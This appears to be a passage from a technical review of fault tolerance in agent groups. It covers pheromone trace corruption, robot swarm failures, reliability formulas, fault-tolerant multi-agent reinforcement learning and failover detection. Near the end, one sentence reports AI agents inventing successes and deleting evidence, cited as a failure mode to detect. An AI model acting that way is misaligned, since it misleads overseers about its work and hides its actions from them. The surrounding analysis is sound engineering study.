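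With two or more depositors, by contrast, the formula does not depend on the strength of the traces. Three agents' traces give a factor of 1.6 whether they are fresh or nearly gone. Corruption that only weakens traces therefore has no effect at these places unless it pushes a trace below the removal threshold of 0.1. Misplaced traces matter much more, because they can revive outdated memories. For example, an agent may have an old memory of food that is now at strength 0.25 and close to deletion, and the food may have since run out. If three agents' food marks end up on that cell by mistake, the memory rises to 0.40, and the agent has a renewed reason to go there.

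The rule also works in only one direction. Traces change memories, but an agent never discounts a trace for disagreeing with its own memory. Because agents leave traces according to what they remember, this makes a false trace more dangerous. If it strengthens an agent's mistaken memory, that agent can leave another trace of the same kind, which counts as further agreement for the next agent.

So the published rule doesn't describe validation. At most, it limits the damage from false traces, because multiplication can only rescale a memory the agent already has. If the agent has no memory of a cell, a false trace there leaves its memory unchanged under this rule alone, though the trace may still affect where the agent walks.

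### Removing two of twelve agents

Khushiyant describes the 0.786 as a 21.4% drop in "system performance" from the level before the removal, and concludes that the group depends on a critical mass of members. The number could measure the whole group's food or the food per agent, and the group's behavior would be quite different in the two cases.

If 0.786 refers to the total, the group collected slightly less than the 10/12 = 0.833 expected from the number of agents left. Each survivor collected on average 0.786/0.833 = 0.94 of what it had collected before, so most of the loss is the missing agents' share.

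If the 0.786 ratio refers to food per agent, as the composite score does, a proportional loss would give a ratio of 1, because each survivor would collect as much as before. On this reading, each survivor collected 21% less, and the group's total fell to 0.786 × 0.833 = 0.655 of its earlier level, a drop of about a third after losing a sixth of the agents.

Other runs in the paper make the second reading hard to believe. On the 15 × 15 grid, agents with memory collected 34.10 units each in a group of 23 and 52.39 each in a group of 11. The smaller group had less than half as many agents but collected 73% as much food in total (576 units against 784), presumably because the agents competed for the same cells. Removing agents should therefore increase how much each remaining agent collects, and shrinking a group from twelve to ten should reduce its total by less than a sixth, at least on a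 grid of that size.

Even a total of 0.786 is then lower than the density runs would suggest. The survivors might have done worse without their teammates' traces, as Khushiyant's "critical mass" implies. Or food might have been running out anyway, and a before/after ratio can't separate that effect from the loss of members. Khushiyant also gives the score as a single number without a spread.

The removal test also does not show whether sharing helped. A removed agent's private memory is lost, but its traces stay on the grid for up to 100 steps and could pass on some of what it knew. Testing this would have required Khushiyant to also remove two agents from a group without traces.

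### Corrupting half of the traces

The second test corrupted the agents' traces to represent faulty sensors and decaying messages, and performance fell by 14.1%. Khushiyant describes the drop as moderate and says the agents' personal memories prevented a catastrophic failure by helping them validate the traces.

The comparison of versions suggests the opposite. Removing every trace lowered the group's performance by 5.5%, while corrupting half of them lowered it by 14.1%. If agents could recognise and ignore bad traces, they would lose at most the benefit of having traces, and their group would do no worse than one without them. If the two figures are comparable, corrupted traces were worse than none, which means that they misled agents that should have been able to detect them from memory.

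The two figures may not be comparable, though. The 5.5% comes from separate runs of seven agents with and without traces, whereas the removal test used twelve agents. The 14.1% is a before/after figure with no matched control. Given the spread of the runs, the true loss from removing the traces could also be as high as 13%, which is close to 14.1%. The evidence leans against validation but doesn't rule it out.

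A simpler explanation for why the group didn't collapse is that it barely depends on traces. At this density, agents with memory and no traces reach 95% of the full group's score, so the group can lose half or all of its traces without much harm, even if no agent checks anything. Private memory protects the group here by giving agents something else to act on. That protection depends on memory being sufficient for the task, and it would disappear in a group that needed its traces.

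Private memory would also be an imperfect check on traces if agents did use it that way. Khushiyant reports a memory accuracy of 0.715 in normal operation. If that is the share of remembered facts that are correct, more than a quarter of an agent's memories would be wrong before any corruption, and an agent that always trusted memory over traces would reject some accurate traces.

A third test made correct information outdated. Khushiyant moved eleven major food sources every 25 steps, so agents had to discard old memories and find the new locations. Traces can last up to 100 steps, so a correct food mark could remain after the food had moved several times. The agents got an adaptation score of 73.698, which Khushiyant interprets as quick adjustment. Without a score for agents that lack memory or traces, or for a group whose food stays in place, we can't tell whether 73.698 is good.

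### Ants that have only trails

*Hacking the Colony* (Aswale, López and colleagues, 2022) shows how corrupted traces can affect simulated agents that have no other information to guide them. Unlike Khushiyant's test, it includes an undamaged control. In the simulation, 1,024 ants search for a single food source and carry the food back to a nest. An ant that has found food leaves a trail of food pheromone on its way home. An ant looking for food samples 32 random points around it and turns towards the one with the strongest pheromone. It keeps no map of where it has been.

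Some of the ants were *detractors*, which laid food pheromone near the nest without having found any food. The others couldn't tell these trails from real ones, and followed them in circles. Each time a detractor passed through the nest, its pheromone returned to full strength, so the false trails never wore out. Each normal ant delivered an average of 21.74 units of food over 50,000 steps without detractors, but only 0.14 when 32 detractors made up 3.13% of the colony. That is a resilience score of 0.006 relative to the colony without detractors, compared with 0.859 for Khushiyant's foragers when half of their traces were corrupted.

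The two scores differ for several reasons besides memory. Khushiyant corrupted the traces that were on the grid at a single moment, and those expire within 100 steps, whereas the detractors laid false trails for the whole run. Aswale and colleagues also concentrated the detractors on the one direction that led to food, because early trials had shown that this worked. In Khushiyant's simulation, food lay all over the grid, so an agent misled about one cell could find food in another.

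Aswale and colleagues tried a remedy that bears on the question of private checks, because it lets an ant's own experience overrule a trail. Each ant has a counter called patience, which runs down while the ant follows food pheromone without finding food. As patience falls, the ant lays more and more of a second, cautionary pheromone. Ants ignore food pheromone wherever the cautionary kind is stronger. With the best settings, the colony with 32 detractors recovered to more than 8 units of food per ant, and over 96% of the normal ants found food at least once. The amount collected per ant was about 57 times what it was without the remedy, but still less than 40% of what the undamaged colony collected.

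The patience counter is a private memory of a single number, which records how long a trail has failed to lead to food. It lets an agent check the trail against its own results and reject it. Khushiyant's agents store far more, up to fifty entries, but the consensus rule gives them no way to use those entries against a trace. Aswale and colleagues also found that when patience ran out too quickly or refilled too slowly, ants began to distrust good trails, and the colony collected only 1 to 5 units per ant. The check failed completely when half the colony were detractors whose pheromone never evaporated, because the warnings faded while the false trails remained.

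Another option is to test information before it becomes shared. *CoMem* (2026), a memory design for groups of agents that keep learning, adds an item to the collective memory only after several agents have repeatedly verified it. Each agent's private memory likewise keeps only knowledge that has often proved valid. Khushiyant's simulation has no such test for traces. One agent's trace is enough to change a teammate's memory, and a second agent's trace changes it more, even if the second agent did not find the food itself.

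### Crowded grids

Khushiyant's groups barely needed traces when seven agents shared 225 cells. With more agents per cell, an agent crosses its teammates' paths more often and finds fresher traces, so traces should become more useful. Khushiyant predicted the density at which they would catch up with memory, using a model with two quantities: *M*, the average strength of the agents' memories, and *T*, the average strength of the traces. In simplified form:

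d*M*/d*t* = *αkT* − *βM*

d*T*/d*t* = *ρM* − *μT*

Agents take up information from traces at rate *α* through *k* neighbours on average, and memories fade at rate *β*. Agents deposit traces in proportion to their memories and to the number of agents per cell, *ρ*, and traces fade at rate *μ*. At low density, memories and traces both fade faster than they renew each other. Above a critical density they reinforce each other and grow:

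*ρ*(critical) = *βμ* / (*αk*)

Khushiyant puts *β* = 1, *μ* = 0.20, *α* = 0.025 and *k* = 3.5 into this formula and gets 0.23 agents per cell, but the decimal point is one place off. The correct result is 0.20 / 0.0875, or about 2.3 agents per cell.

Khushiyant then compared groups that used memory with groups that had only traces, at densities up to 0.30. The table shows some of the results.

| Grid | Agents | Agents per cell | Food per agent, memory | Food per agent, traces only | Composite score, memory | Composite score, traces only |
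|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 11 | 0.049 | 52.39 | 29.17 | 18.70 | 11.15 |
| 15 × 15 | 56 | 0.249 | 16.93 | 14.86 | 24.79 | 24.84 |
| 30 × 30 | 180 | 0.200 | 25.48 | 21.12 | 36.61 | 49.81 |
| 30 × 30 | 270 | 0.300 | 17.58 | 15.21 | 35.82 | 49.94 |
| 50 × 50 | 500 | 0.200 | 28.72 | 24.75 | 75.04 | 104.58 |
| 50 × 50 | 625 | 0.250 | 22.62 | 19.71 | 77.11 | 103.64 |

On the small grid, the composite scores of the two kinds of group converged and were equal at about 0.25 agents per cell. On the larger grids, the groups with only traces scored 34 to 39% higher at every density from 0.20 up. Khushiyant takes this as confirmation of the predicted density of 0.23 to within 13%, and recommends designs built around memory below 0.2 agents per cell and around traces above it.

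That advice does not hold when the goal is to collect food. The agents with memory collected more food at every density in the study, and their lead was still 15 to 22% on the larger grids. The composite score must also follow a different formula here than in the comparison of seven agents. With a weight of 15 on food, the 625 agents with memory would have scored at least 15 × 22.62 = 339, but the reported score is 77. Since the groups with only traces found less food, their lead in the composite score has to come from exploration or coordination. How much those matter depends on the job, and a team searching a building may care most about coverage.

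The experiments don't confirm the prediction either. With the arithmetic corrected, the predicted density of 2.3 is more than seven times the highest that Khushiyant tested. The equations also describe a different event, the point where memories and traces begin to sustain each other in a group that has both. In a group without memory, *M* = 0 and the second equation makes the traces fade away, so the model can't predict when such a group will overtake one with memory. The figure of 2.3 is also uncertain, because it depends on *β* = 1, a normalisation, while *α* and *μ* are rates per step. If memories faded by about 2.5% per step, as traces do on average before removals, the same formula would give 0.06. On the larger grids, the groups with only traces were already well ahead at 0.20, the lowest density in this series. The crossover on those grids could lie anywhere between 0.20 and the densities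 of 0.01 agents per cell or less that Khushiyant tested separately.

Experiments with real robots suggest that crowding can make traces less useful. In *Testing the limits of pheromone stigmergy in high-density robot swarms*, Hunt, Jones and Hauert (2019) used more than 300 Kilobots, very small and simple laboratory robots, in a closed arena. The robots had to spread out over the arena, and each avoided places that others had marked. As the swarm grew denser, this rule came to perform no better than random walking by robots that ignored one another, and then worse. Khushiyant's foragers follow marks to food rather than avoiding them, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But the Kilobot results make it risky to assume that more agents per cell will always make traces more reliable.

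### Runs that would test the explanation

Khushiyant did not corrupt traces at high density, and did not test groups without memory under corruption at any density. The code, tracemind, is public along with the raw data from the main comparison, so other researchers could add the missing runs without building a new simulation.

| Run to add | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Twelve undamaged agents over the same steps | How much performance changes during a run without any damage |
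| Ten agents from the start | Whether the survivors of a loss do worse than a group that was always that size |
| Two of twelve agents removed, memory but no traces | Whether traces preserve some of what the lost agents knew |
| Twelve agents with memory and no traces | Whether corrupted traces are worse than none |
| Half the traces corrupted, consensus rule switched off | Whether the harm comes through altered memories or through agents walking towards false marks |
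| Half the traces corrupted, traces only, at 0.20 agents per cell or more | Whether agents without memory suffer more where traces matter |

The fourth run is the easiest test of Khushiyant's explanation. If agents filter out bad traces, the group with corrupted traces should collect at least as much food as the group with no traces.

The last run needs a crowded grid. At low density, agents with only traces did no better than agents with neither traces nor memory, so corrupting the traces would barely reduce the food they collect. Their resilience score would probably stay close to 1, well above the 0.859 of the group with memory, even though they would collect little more than half as much food.

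## What a group loses when members stop or partly fail

When Khushiyant's foragers lost two members, the group's output fell by slightly more than those members' share, with a resilience score of 0.786. Other groups lose far less, and some stop working after a single failure. The loss depends mostly on how the members rely on one another and how many there were at the start.

### Why losses are seldom proportional

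Spare capacity limits how much performance a group loses when members stop. Suppose the six search robots need 40 minutes to check the office block and have an hour to do it. Five robots need 48 minutes and four need exactly an hour, so the team can lose a third of its members and still finish on time. *Fast Uniform Dispersion of a Crash-prone Swarm* (2019) describes a swarm that draws on a vast reserve of robots to spread through an unknown environment. The robots crash frequently. Each follows a simple local rule, and the swarm's performance declines gradually as crashes become more common.

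Losing a member can slow a group more when its members have specialised roles. Suppose the six robots work in three pairs, one searching rooms, one clearing rubble and one carrying people out, and the mission moves at the pace of the slowest pair. If each robot can do only its own job, losing one robot halves the pace. If every robot can do every job, the five remaining robots can divide the work evenly and the pace falls by only a sixth, but every robot has to carry the equipment for all three jobs.

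When a task needs a minimum number of members, losing a few can make the whole group fail. Five working e-pucks can reach their beacon but four cannot, so a swarm of five fails if it loses one. *Improved Swarm Engineering* (Harwell and Gini, 2020) describes a more gradual version of this effect. It defines a swarm as showing emergence when its robots achieve more by interacting than the same number would independently, which begins at 50 robots in the paper's illustration. If a swarm just above that size falls below it, the swarm loses this extra output as well as the missing robots' own work.

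Robots in a crowded group get in one another's way, which reduces the group's output. A group that is too large for its space can therefore lose members and do as well as before, or better.

Many groups show all of these effects at different sizes. Output may rise steeply once there are enough members to cooperate, then level off, and finally fall when members crowd one another. Two failures can therefore severely reduce a small group's output, reduce a medium-sized group's output in proportion to the members lost, and increase an overcrowded group's output.

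### Groups that need k of their N members

Reliability engineers have a standard formula for groups with a minimum size. A *k-out-of-N* system works as long as at least *k* of its *N* members work. If each member survives the mission with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that enough of them survive is

*R* = Σ C(*N*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *i*), with *i* running from *k* to *N*

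C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* members survive. If a group of ten needs at least nine members, and each member has a 90% chance of survival, the sum has two terms. The probability that all ten survive is 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349, and the probability that exactly nine survive is 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 = 0.387. The group's reliability is their sum, 0.736.

| Members | Reliability if the group needs 90% of them | Reliability if the group needs 80% of them |
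|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.736 | 0.930 |
| 20 | 0.677 | 0.957 |
| 50 | 0.616 | 0.991 |
| 100 | 0.583 | 0.999 |

Both columns assume that each member has a 90% chance of surviving. Reliability rises with group size in one column and falls in the other because the share of members that survive varies less in a larger group. That share averages 90%, with a standard deviation of 9.5 percentage points for ten members and 3 points for a hundred. In a group of a hundred, it almost never falls as low as 80%. But if the group needs 90%, the requirement equals the average, and reliability drifts towards one half as the group grows. Size helps only when the required share is below the survival rate, and a group of a hundred that needs 95 members has a reliability of only 0.058.

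The outcome is different when a group needs a fixed number of members rather than a fixed share. A group of ten robots that needs any five of them to work has a reliability above 0.999, and each additional robot raises it further. Anyone who argues that a swarm is safe because it is large therefore needs to show which kind of requirement it has.

The formula also assumes that robots fail independently. If there is a 5% chance that one software bug stops every robot at once, no group of those robots can be more than 95% reliable, whatever its size.

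### Robots that fail but stay in the swarm

Bjerknes and Winfield applied the formula to their ten e-pucks, with *k* = 5. They took the failure rate from a two-year study of 13 robots from three manufacturers, which found a mean time between failures of eight hours. At that rate, a robot has a 90% chance of lasting 51 minutes. The formula gives the swarm a reliability of 0.995 after 100 minutes, 0.92 after 200 and 0.71 after 300. At its measured speed, the swarm would cover about 12 metres in the first 100 minutes.

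These figures treat a failed robot as absent, but a stationary robot in the middle of a moving swarm can delay the rest. Bjerknes and Winfield therefore measured the swarm's *self-repair time*, the time from the failure until the last of the other robots has escaped the failed one's influence. They ran each case ten times.

| Failure | Mean self-repair time |
|---|---|
| A failed robot that does not slow the swarm (notional baseline) | 328 s |
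| One robot completely dead | 387 s |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 s |
| One robot with dead motors and working infrared | 879 s |
| Two robots with dead motors and working infrared | 1,279 s, and in four of the ten runs the swarm never reached the beacon |

A dead robot added about a minute to the baseline time, while a robot with dead motors added more than nine. The delay was longer because a robot with dead motors keeps flashing the infrared light that its neighbours turn towards when they have drifted too far apart. The swarm breaks free only when its pull towards the beacon is stronger than its pull towards that robot. In some runs, as many as three healthy robots stayed behind with the failed ones. The infrared signal is a very simple form of shared information. It correctly marks the robot as a member of the swarm, but the others respond as though the robot could still move.

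Winfield and Nembrini had anticipated this *anchoring* in their analysis of a related swarm that stays together by radio. In that swarm, a robot with failed motors still helps hold the group together and relay messages, so it does no harm until the swarm has to move. They judged that a failed beacon sensor would be almost undetectable in the swarm's behavior, because the movement comes from a difference between two large parts of the group, and one robot hardly changes either. They assumed that fewer than 5% of the robots had failed.

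Anchoring changes what happens as a swarm grows. In the e-puck swarm, speed falls in proportion to 1/√*N* and diameter grows in proportion to √*N*. After a failure at a random place, the swarm has to travel half its diameter on average, so the self-repair time is proportional to *N*:

*t*(repair) = *S* × *N*, with *S* = 879 s / 10 = 87.9 s per robot

Bjerknes and Winfield assumed from their trials that a swarm can repair itself if no more than 10% of its robots have failed. They then used the *k*-out-of-*N* formula to calculate the probability that at least 90% would survive the repair time, which is 0.97 for 10 robots, 0.89 for 20 and 0.51 for 40. Larger swarms do worse because they take longer to repair themselves, and more of their robots break down during that time. At about 35 robots, each robot's chance of surviving one repair falls to 90%, the same as the required share. Beyond that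 size, adding robots only makes the swarm less reliable.

The swarm tolerates completely dead robots much better. It always recovered when two of ten robots were dead, which suggests a tolerance of 20%, and the repair constant is 38.7 seconds per robot. With those figures, a swarm of 100 would have a reliability of 0.99, and the crossover would come at about 170 robots.

These numbers are based on a single swarm size. Bjerknes and Winfield acknowledge that the 10% tolerance may not hold in larger swarms, and the figure of 40 robots assumes that every failure is the worst kind. Their argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, though. If repair time grows with the swarm while each robot's failure rate stays the same, the swarm will at some size be unable to escape from its failed members quickly enough. Designers can raise that limit with more reliable robots or by making a faulty robot switch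 itself off, but they can't assume that adding robots will help.

### Foragers that wear out

Switching off faulty robots stops them from anchoring the group, but they remain as obstacles. In *Anticipating Degradation*, O'Keeffe simulated both problems with groups of 5, 10 and 20 two-wheeled robots, which carried items from three sites back to a base for 15 minutes. In each test, the motors or sensors of 20, 40 or 60% of the robots wore out gradually, typically failing completely after about five minutes. The arena was either open or divided by three corridors, each two metres wide. The robots either knew their own position or had to stay in contact with the base through a chain of other robots. A robot that lost its place in the chain stopped moving.

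The table shows seven of the combinations. The share of output kept is estimated by multiplying O'Keeffe's median harvest for healthy and faulty robots by the number of each.

| Arena and navigation | Robots | Fault | Items per robot, no faults | Items per healthy robot | Items per faulty robot | Share of output kept | Share of healthy robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, position known | 10 | Motors, 40% | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
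| Open, position known | 10 | Sensors, 60% | 10 | 11 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Corridors, position known | 10 | Motors, 40% | 6 | 8 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Corridors, position known | 20 | Motors, 20% | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Open, chain | 10 | Sensors, 60% | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Corridors, chain | 20 | Motors, 20% | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Corridors, chain | 10 | Motors, 20% | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

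Failures reduced the harvest only slightly when each robot worked alone and the fault was mild. A robot with a known position stopped finding items only after its sensors had lost nearly all their range, so the group kept about four-fifths of its harvest even when 60% of the sensors failed. Motor failures in the open arena reduced the harvest by roughly the share of robots that had failed.

Failures did the most harm where robots depended on one another. In the open arena, when 60% of the group had failing sensors, healthy robots that knew their position collected 11 items each, but healthy robots in a chain collected only 5. A robot with a short sensing range could strand every robot further along the chain. When ten robots used a chain in the corridors, two motor failures reduced the healthy robots' median harvest from 4 items to 0. A group of twenty there had enough robots to maintain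 the chain, and its harvest fell only in proportion to the number of failed robots. Five robots could not form a useful chain in the corridors even when all of them worked.

Healthy robots sometimes collected more when others failed. In the corridors, those that knew their position collected 8 items each instead of 6 when four of the ten robots had failing motors. O'Keeffe attributes such gains to robots breaking down outside the corridors, which reduced traffic inside. By the estimate above, the group of twenty lost nothing when four of its robots failed. The figures are medians of ten runs, in whole items, so a difference of one item per robot could be chance, but the contrast between the chain and the independent robots is much larger.

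Where a robot stops also matters. In further tests, O'Keeffe shut down faulty robots where they stood and sent in replacements, which wore out in turn. Working robots spent extra time steering around the stopped ones, which made them more likely to fail there too, so the obstacle grew. In the corridors, stopped robots sometimes blocked the way to the items completely. These failures broke the *k*-out-of-*N* formula's assumption of independence, and each one made the next more harmful.

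How much harm a fault does depends on how many healthy members the task needs. O'Keeffe and Millard (2023), in *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms*, simulated five robots digging a tunnel 80 centimetres wide. The robots had to maintain a chain of contact with the entrance, but the tunnel never grew longer than 1.6 metres, so one robot with good sensors was enough to link the others. Sensor wear in up to four robots made little difference, but when all five robots' sensors wore out, the swarm completely lost track of its position. In a longer tunnel, which would need more links, the swarm would presumably fail sooner. Worn digging tools did much more harm, partly because a robot that could no longer dig blocked the others from the soil face.

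### Few capable robots or many simple ones

A designer with a fixed budget can't simply add robots, because more robots usually means simpler ones that break more often. Soma, Talamali and colleagues (2026), in *Split over n resource sharing problem*, simulated this choice. They divided a disc of fixed area into *n* equal smaller discs, from 1 to 1,000, which wandered at random over a square arena and had to cover all of it. An agent's probability of failing for good at each step rose with the number of agents:

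*q*(*n*) = 0.1 × (1 − 1/*n*^*a*)

With *a* = 0.01, large groups stayed ahead of a single agent throughout, while small groups eventually fell behind it. With *a* = 0.1, the single agent overtook groups of every size early in the run.

The reason is how much area each group could sweep before its agents failed. All agents moved at the same speed, so 1,000 small discs swept about 32 times as much ground per step as one large disc. With *a* = 0.01, each small disc lasted 150 steps on average, and together they could sweep 4.7 times the area of the arena. Ten agents lasted about 440 steps each but could sweep only 1.4 times the arena, which was too little because their random paths kept crossing. With *a* = 0.1, the thousand agents lasted 20 steps each and could sweep only 0.63 of the arena, so they could not have finished even if their paths had never overlapped.

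The simulation's results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that a single agent has a failure rate of zero, which leaves out the main risk of relying on one robot. The second is that small robots are as fast as large ones, which is seldom true. Soma and colleagues also let speed fall with size in runs without failures. Groups of all sizes covered the arena equally well when speed was proportional to an agent's radius, but a single agent did best when speed was proportional to its area. Splitting the budget is therefore a good choice only if small robots stay reasonably fast and reliable, and if the single large one could fail too.

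### Why trained teams break when a member stops

The robots described so far follow hand-written rules, and a healthy robot keeps following them when a teammate fails. Teams trained by reinforcement learning have an additional problem, because their members learned to act as part of a full team.

A team can do worse after losing a member partly because the remaining agents face unfamiliar input. Shi, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained three simulated predators to chase a prey with MADDPG, an algorithm in which each agent learns from everyone's observations but later acts only on its own. The team completed the task in 87.2% of episodes when all three worked, but in only 38.2% when one stopped at the fifth step. In one such episode, the failed predator had been the communication link between the other two. They still approached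 the prey, but then wandered in a corner while it escaped. They had never trained with a teammate that neither moved nor sent messages, and had no reason during training to learn how to hunt as a pair.

An agent can learn to depend on a teammate even when losing that teammate doesn't change the agent's input. In *Coach-Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) placed two agents on a 10 × 10 grid, where they had to press two buttons within 20 steps. Each agent could see only its own position. After ordinary training with QMIX, a widely used algorithm for cooperative teams, each agent went straight to the nearer button and then wandered aimlessly. This worked perfectly when both agents were functioning. When one was broken from the start, the other pressed its own button and never tried the second.

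Agents that had trained with crashes went on to the second button. They did not need to know whether their partner had failed, because going on does no harm when the partner is working. The game ends when both buttons are down. In some other tasks, checking on a partner's work as a precaution takes time away from other work.

Ordinary training can also stop before agents learn the tactics a weakened team needs. In one StarCraft II scenario, Zhao and colleagues saw that a full team could win simply by attacking, so training did little to encourage more skilful tactics.

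### Training with deliberate failures

The obvious remedy is to make agents fail during training, as the drone researchers did when they varied the size of the drone team, but it is hard to choose how often. Agents learn little from failures that are rare, and they may not learn to cooperate at all if failures are too common.

Zhao and colleagues, who believed theirs was the first study of crashes in such teams, gave the choice to a simple program that they called a coach. Before each episode every agent crashes with probability *α*, and the coach adjusts *α* according to how well the team did:

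*α*(next) = *α* + *ρ* × (*I* − *α*)

*I* is 1 if the team reached a performance threshold and 0 otherwise, and *ρ* sets the size of the adjustment. At *α* = 0.05 and *ρ* = 0.003, a success raises the crash rate by 0.00285 and a failure lowers it by 0.00015. The rate therefore climbs until the team misses the threshold most of the time. The coach also discards draws with too many crashed agents.

The tests used four StarCraft II battles, in which crashed units acted at random. The table gives the average percentage of games won over five training runs, for crash rates of 1% and 10%.

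| Battle | QMIX, 1% | QMIX with coach, 1% | QMIX, 10% | QMIX with coach, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 67.0 | 88.6 | 56.9 | 79.2 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against the same | 85.3 | 88.0 | 43.6 | 51.7 |
| 8 Marines against 5 Zealots | 94.1 | 94.2 | 71.6 | 81.1 |
| 8 Stalkers against 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots | 88.6 | 93.9 | 68.6 | 71.3 |

The coach raised every average, but not always by making the team better at handling crashes. In the first battle, 97% of games at a 1% crash rate have no crashed unit, so nearly all of the 21.6-point gain must come from better ordinary play. Raising the crash rate from 1% to 10% lowered the average by about the same amount without the coach (10.1 points) as with it (9.4 points). The Marines' tolerance for crashes improved more clearly, with a drop of 13.1 points instead of 22.5, while the eight Stalkers' tolerance did not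 improve. Training with the wrong crash rate can also hurt results. A constant 1% rate in training lowered the Marines' results at a 1% test rate from 94.1 to 86.9.

In both training and testing, crashed units acted at random from the start of the game to the end, so the results don't show how the teams would cope with a unit that fails partway through or stops acting.

Shi and colleagues trained agents on tasks in which one agent fails at a random moment and can no longer move, sense or communicate. Their method, AACFT, replaces the failed agent's data in the training input with an extreme value that stands out from normal readings. It also adds *attention*, a mechanism that learns how much weight to give each part of the input. This lets the method ignore a failed teammate that no longer matters or concentrate on one that still does. In one of the four tasks, an agent has to go back to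 a failed teammate to recover resources before the chase continues. The agent's attention moved entirely to the teammate's position after the failure, then shifted back to the prey after the recovery.

The method also replays the hardest moments from earlier episodes more often than easy ones. Late in training, this increased the share of replayed moments that came after a failure by nearly 30%. In the hardest task, where two patrolling agents must start hunting whatever disabled the third, the team learned almost nothing without this prioritization.

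AACFT completed 84.1% of episodes with no failure, 78.9% when the failure came at step 5, 77.0% at step 10 and 80.8% at step 20, over 2,000 episodes for each. Shi and colleagues do not name the task for these figures, so comparing them directly with the fall from 87.2% to 38.2% is risky, but the loss from an early failure is clearly much smaller. The tests again match the training, with one of three agents permanently stopped. Each agent's input also labels every teammate as normal, out of range or failed, so the agents never have to work out whether a silent teammate has broken down or only moved too far away. Real robots may lack this information.

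Random failures in training waste effort on moments when a failure hardly matters. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, instead train an opponent to choose them. Their method, MARTA, adds a program called the Switcher, which decides at each step whether an agent should malfunction and which one. A second program, the Adversary, then controls that agent, either at random or so as to do the most damage. The Switcher maximises

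−E[ Σ *γ*^*t* × (*r*(*t*) + *c* × *f*(*t*)) ]

where *r*(*t*) is the team's reward at step *t*, *f*(*t*) is 1 if the Switcher causes a fault and 0 otherwise, *c* is the price of a fault, and *γ* gives less weight to later steps. The Switcher gains when the team does badly but pays for each fault, so it learns to use faults only where they cost the team more than *c*. In a traffic simulation, it concentrated them at junctions and at the points where vehicles enter and leave. With *c* near zero it can interfere everywhere, which tends to make agents overcautious. A variant limits the number of faults instead of charging for them.

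Mguni and colleagues added MARTA to QMIX and to VDN, a simpler algorithm of the same family, and compared final rewards in tests with faults. Higher rewards are better in every row, including those with negative values.

| Task | QMIX | QMIX with MARTA | VDN | VDN with MARTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Junction | −54.2 | −48.2 | −40.1 | −24.9 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
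| SimpleTag (a group chase) | 395 | 480 | 347 | 420 |
| StarCraft, 3 Marines | 1.14 | 2.45 | 2.57 | 5.57 |
| StarCraft, 8 Marines | 4.18 | 4.57 | 5.08 | 5.58 |
| StarCraft, 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots | 4.87 | 6.08 | 6.05 | 7.31 |

MARTA improved results in all twelve comparisons. The largest gain, 116.7% for VDN with three Marines, is one of the least certain, because the standard deviation of the plain VDN score over three training runs was 3.14, more than the score itself. The StarCraft benchmark normally scales rewards so that a perfect game earns 20. If Mguni and colleagues kept that scale, even the improved teams performed badly. The extra difficulty can also slow learning. On Traffic Junction, QMIX with MARTA finished ahead of plain QMIX but earned less over training as a whole.

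The faults in this table followed the same pattern in training and testing. Mguni and colleagues also tested MARTA on faults that differed from those in training, and compared it with EIR, an earlier method for teams with unreliable members. When one particular agent malfunctioned in both training and testing, the two methods did about equally well. When any agent could malfunction at any step during the tests, MARTA did better in all four environments, with fewer collisions in traffic and more captures in the chase. This is the best evidence from the three methods that a team can handle failures it did not train on, although only who failed and when changed. A malfunctioning agent still took actions chosen by the Adversary for a while and could then recover, so these tests don't show how the team would do if that agent stopped permanently.

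## Detecting and replacing a failed member

Instead of managing with fewer members, a group can use *failover*, in which it detects that a member has failed and gives its role to another. When a robot in the office block goes silent, its teammates have to notice and decide whether it has actually failed. If it has, they choose a replacement, tell it which floor to search and which rooms are finished, and resume the search. Recovering the list of finished rooms is often the hardest part, because some of it may have been stored only in the lost robot's memory.

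### Silence and timeouts

Members usually detect a failure through *heartbeats*, short messages that each member sends at regular intervals. When a member's heartbeats stop for longer than a set time, the others treat it as failed. *HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a smart home in which a few language-model agents manage the lights, speakers and television. A root agent marks another agent as unresponsive when its heartbeat is missing for two intervals in a row, 60 seconds by default. Waiting for a second missed heartbeat keeps one lost message from triggering a replacement.

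A short timeout finds failures quickly but also flags members that are only slow. *MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) tested three timeouts on teams of agents that built web applications with injected faults. The teams passed 43.7% of the tests with a 100-second timeout, 52.7% with 200 seconds and 50.4% with 300 seconds. The shortest timeout probably cut off agents that were still working.

A false alarm wastes the member's work in progress, which the group must then redo. It can also leave two members with the same role. If the silent robot was only behind a thick wall, two robots will search the same floor, which only wastes time. In a smart home, an agent that comes back may carry out an outdated command. HearthNet therefore labels each command with the version of the shared record the agent was using and attaches a permission that soon expires. Zhan and colleagues restarted an agent and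 had it repeat a command from before the restart. The root agent rejected all five outdated commands and all five invalid permissions, but no valid ones.

### Members that respond but work badly

Timeouts do not catch a member that answers promptly with bad work. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for how agents report their state, therefore includes health and current tasks in that state, as well as whether the agent is alive. An agent's own report may also be unreliable. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) lists failures in which a bad plan still returns an HTTP success code, and others in which agents invent successes or delete evidence.

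*MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies *gray failures*, in which an agent keeps responding in the right format but becomes worse at some tasks for a sustained period. A single wrong answer is weak evidence of a gray failure, because healthy agents also make mistakes. The group therefore needs to judge from many outputs and protect its current work in the meantime.

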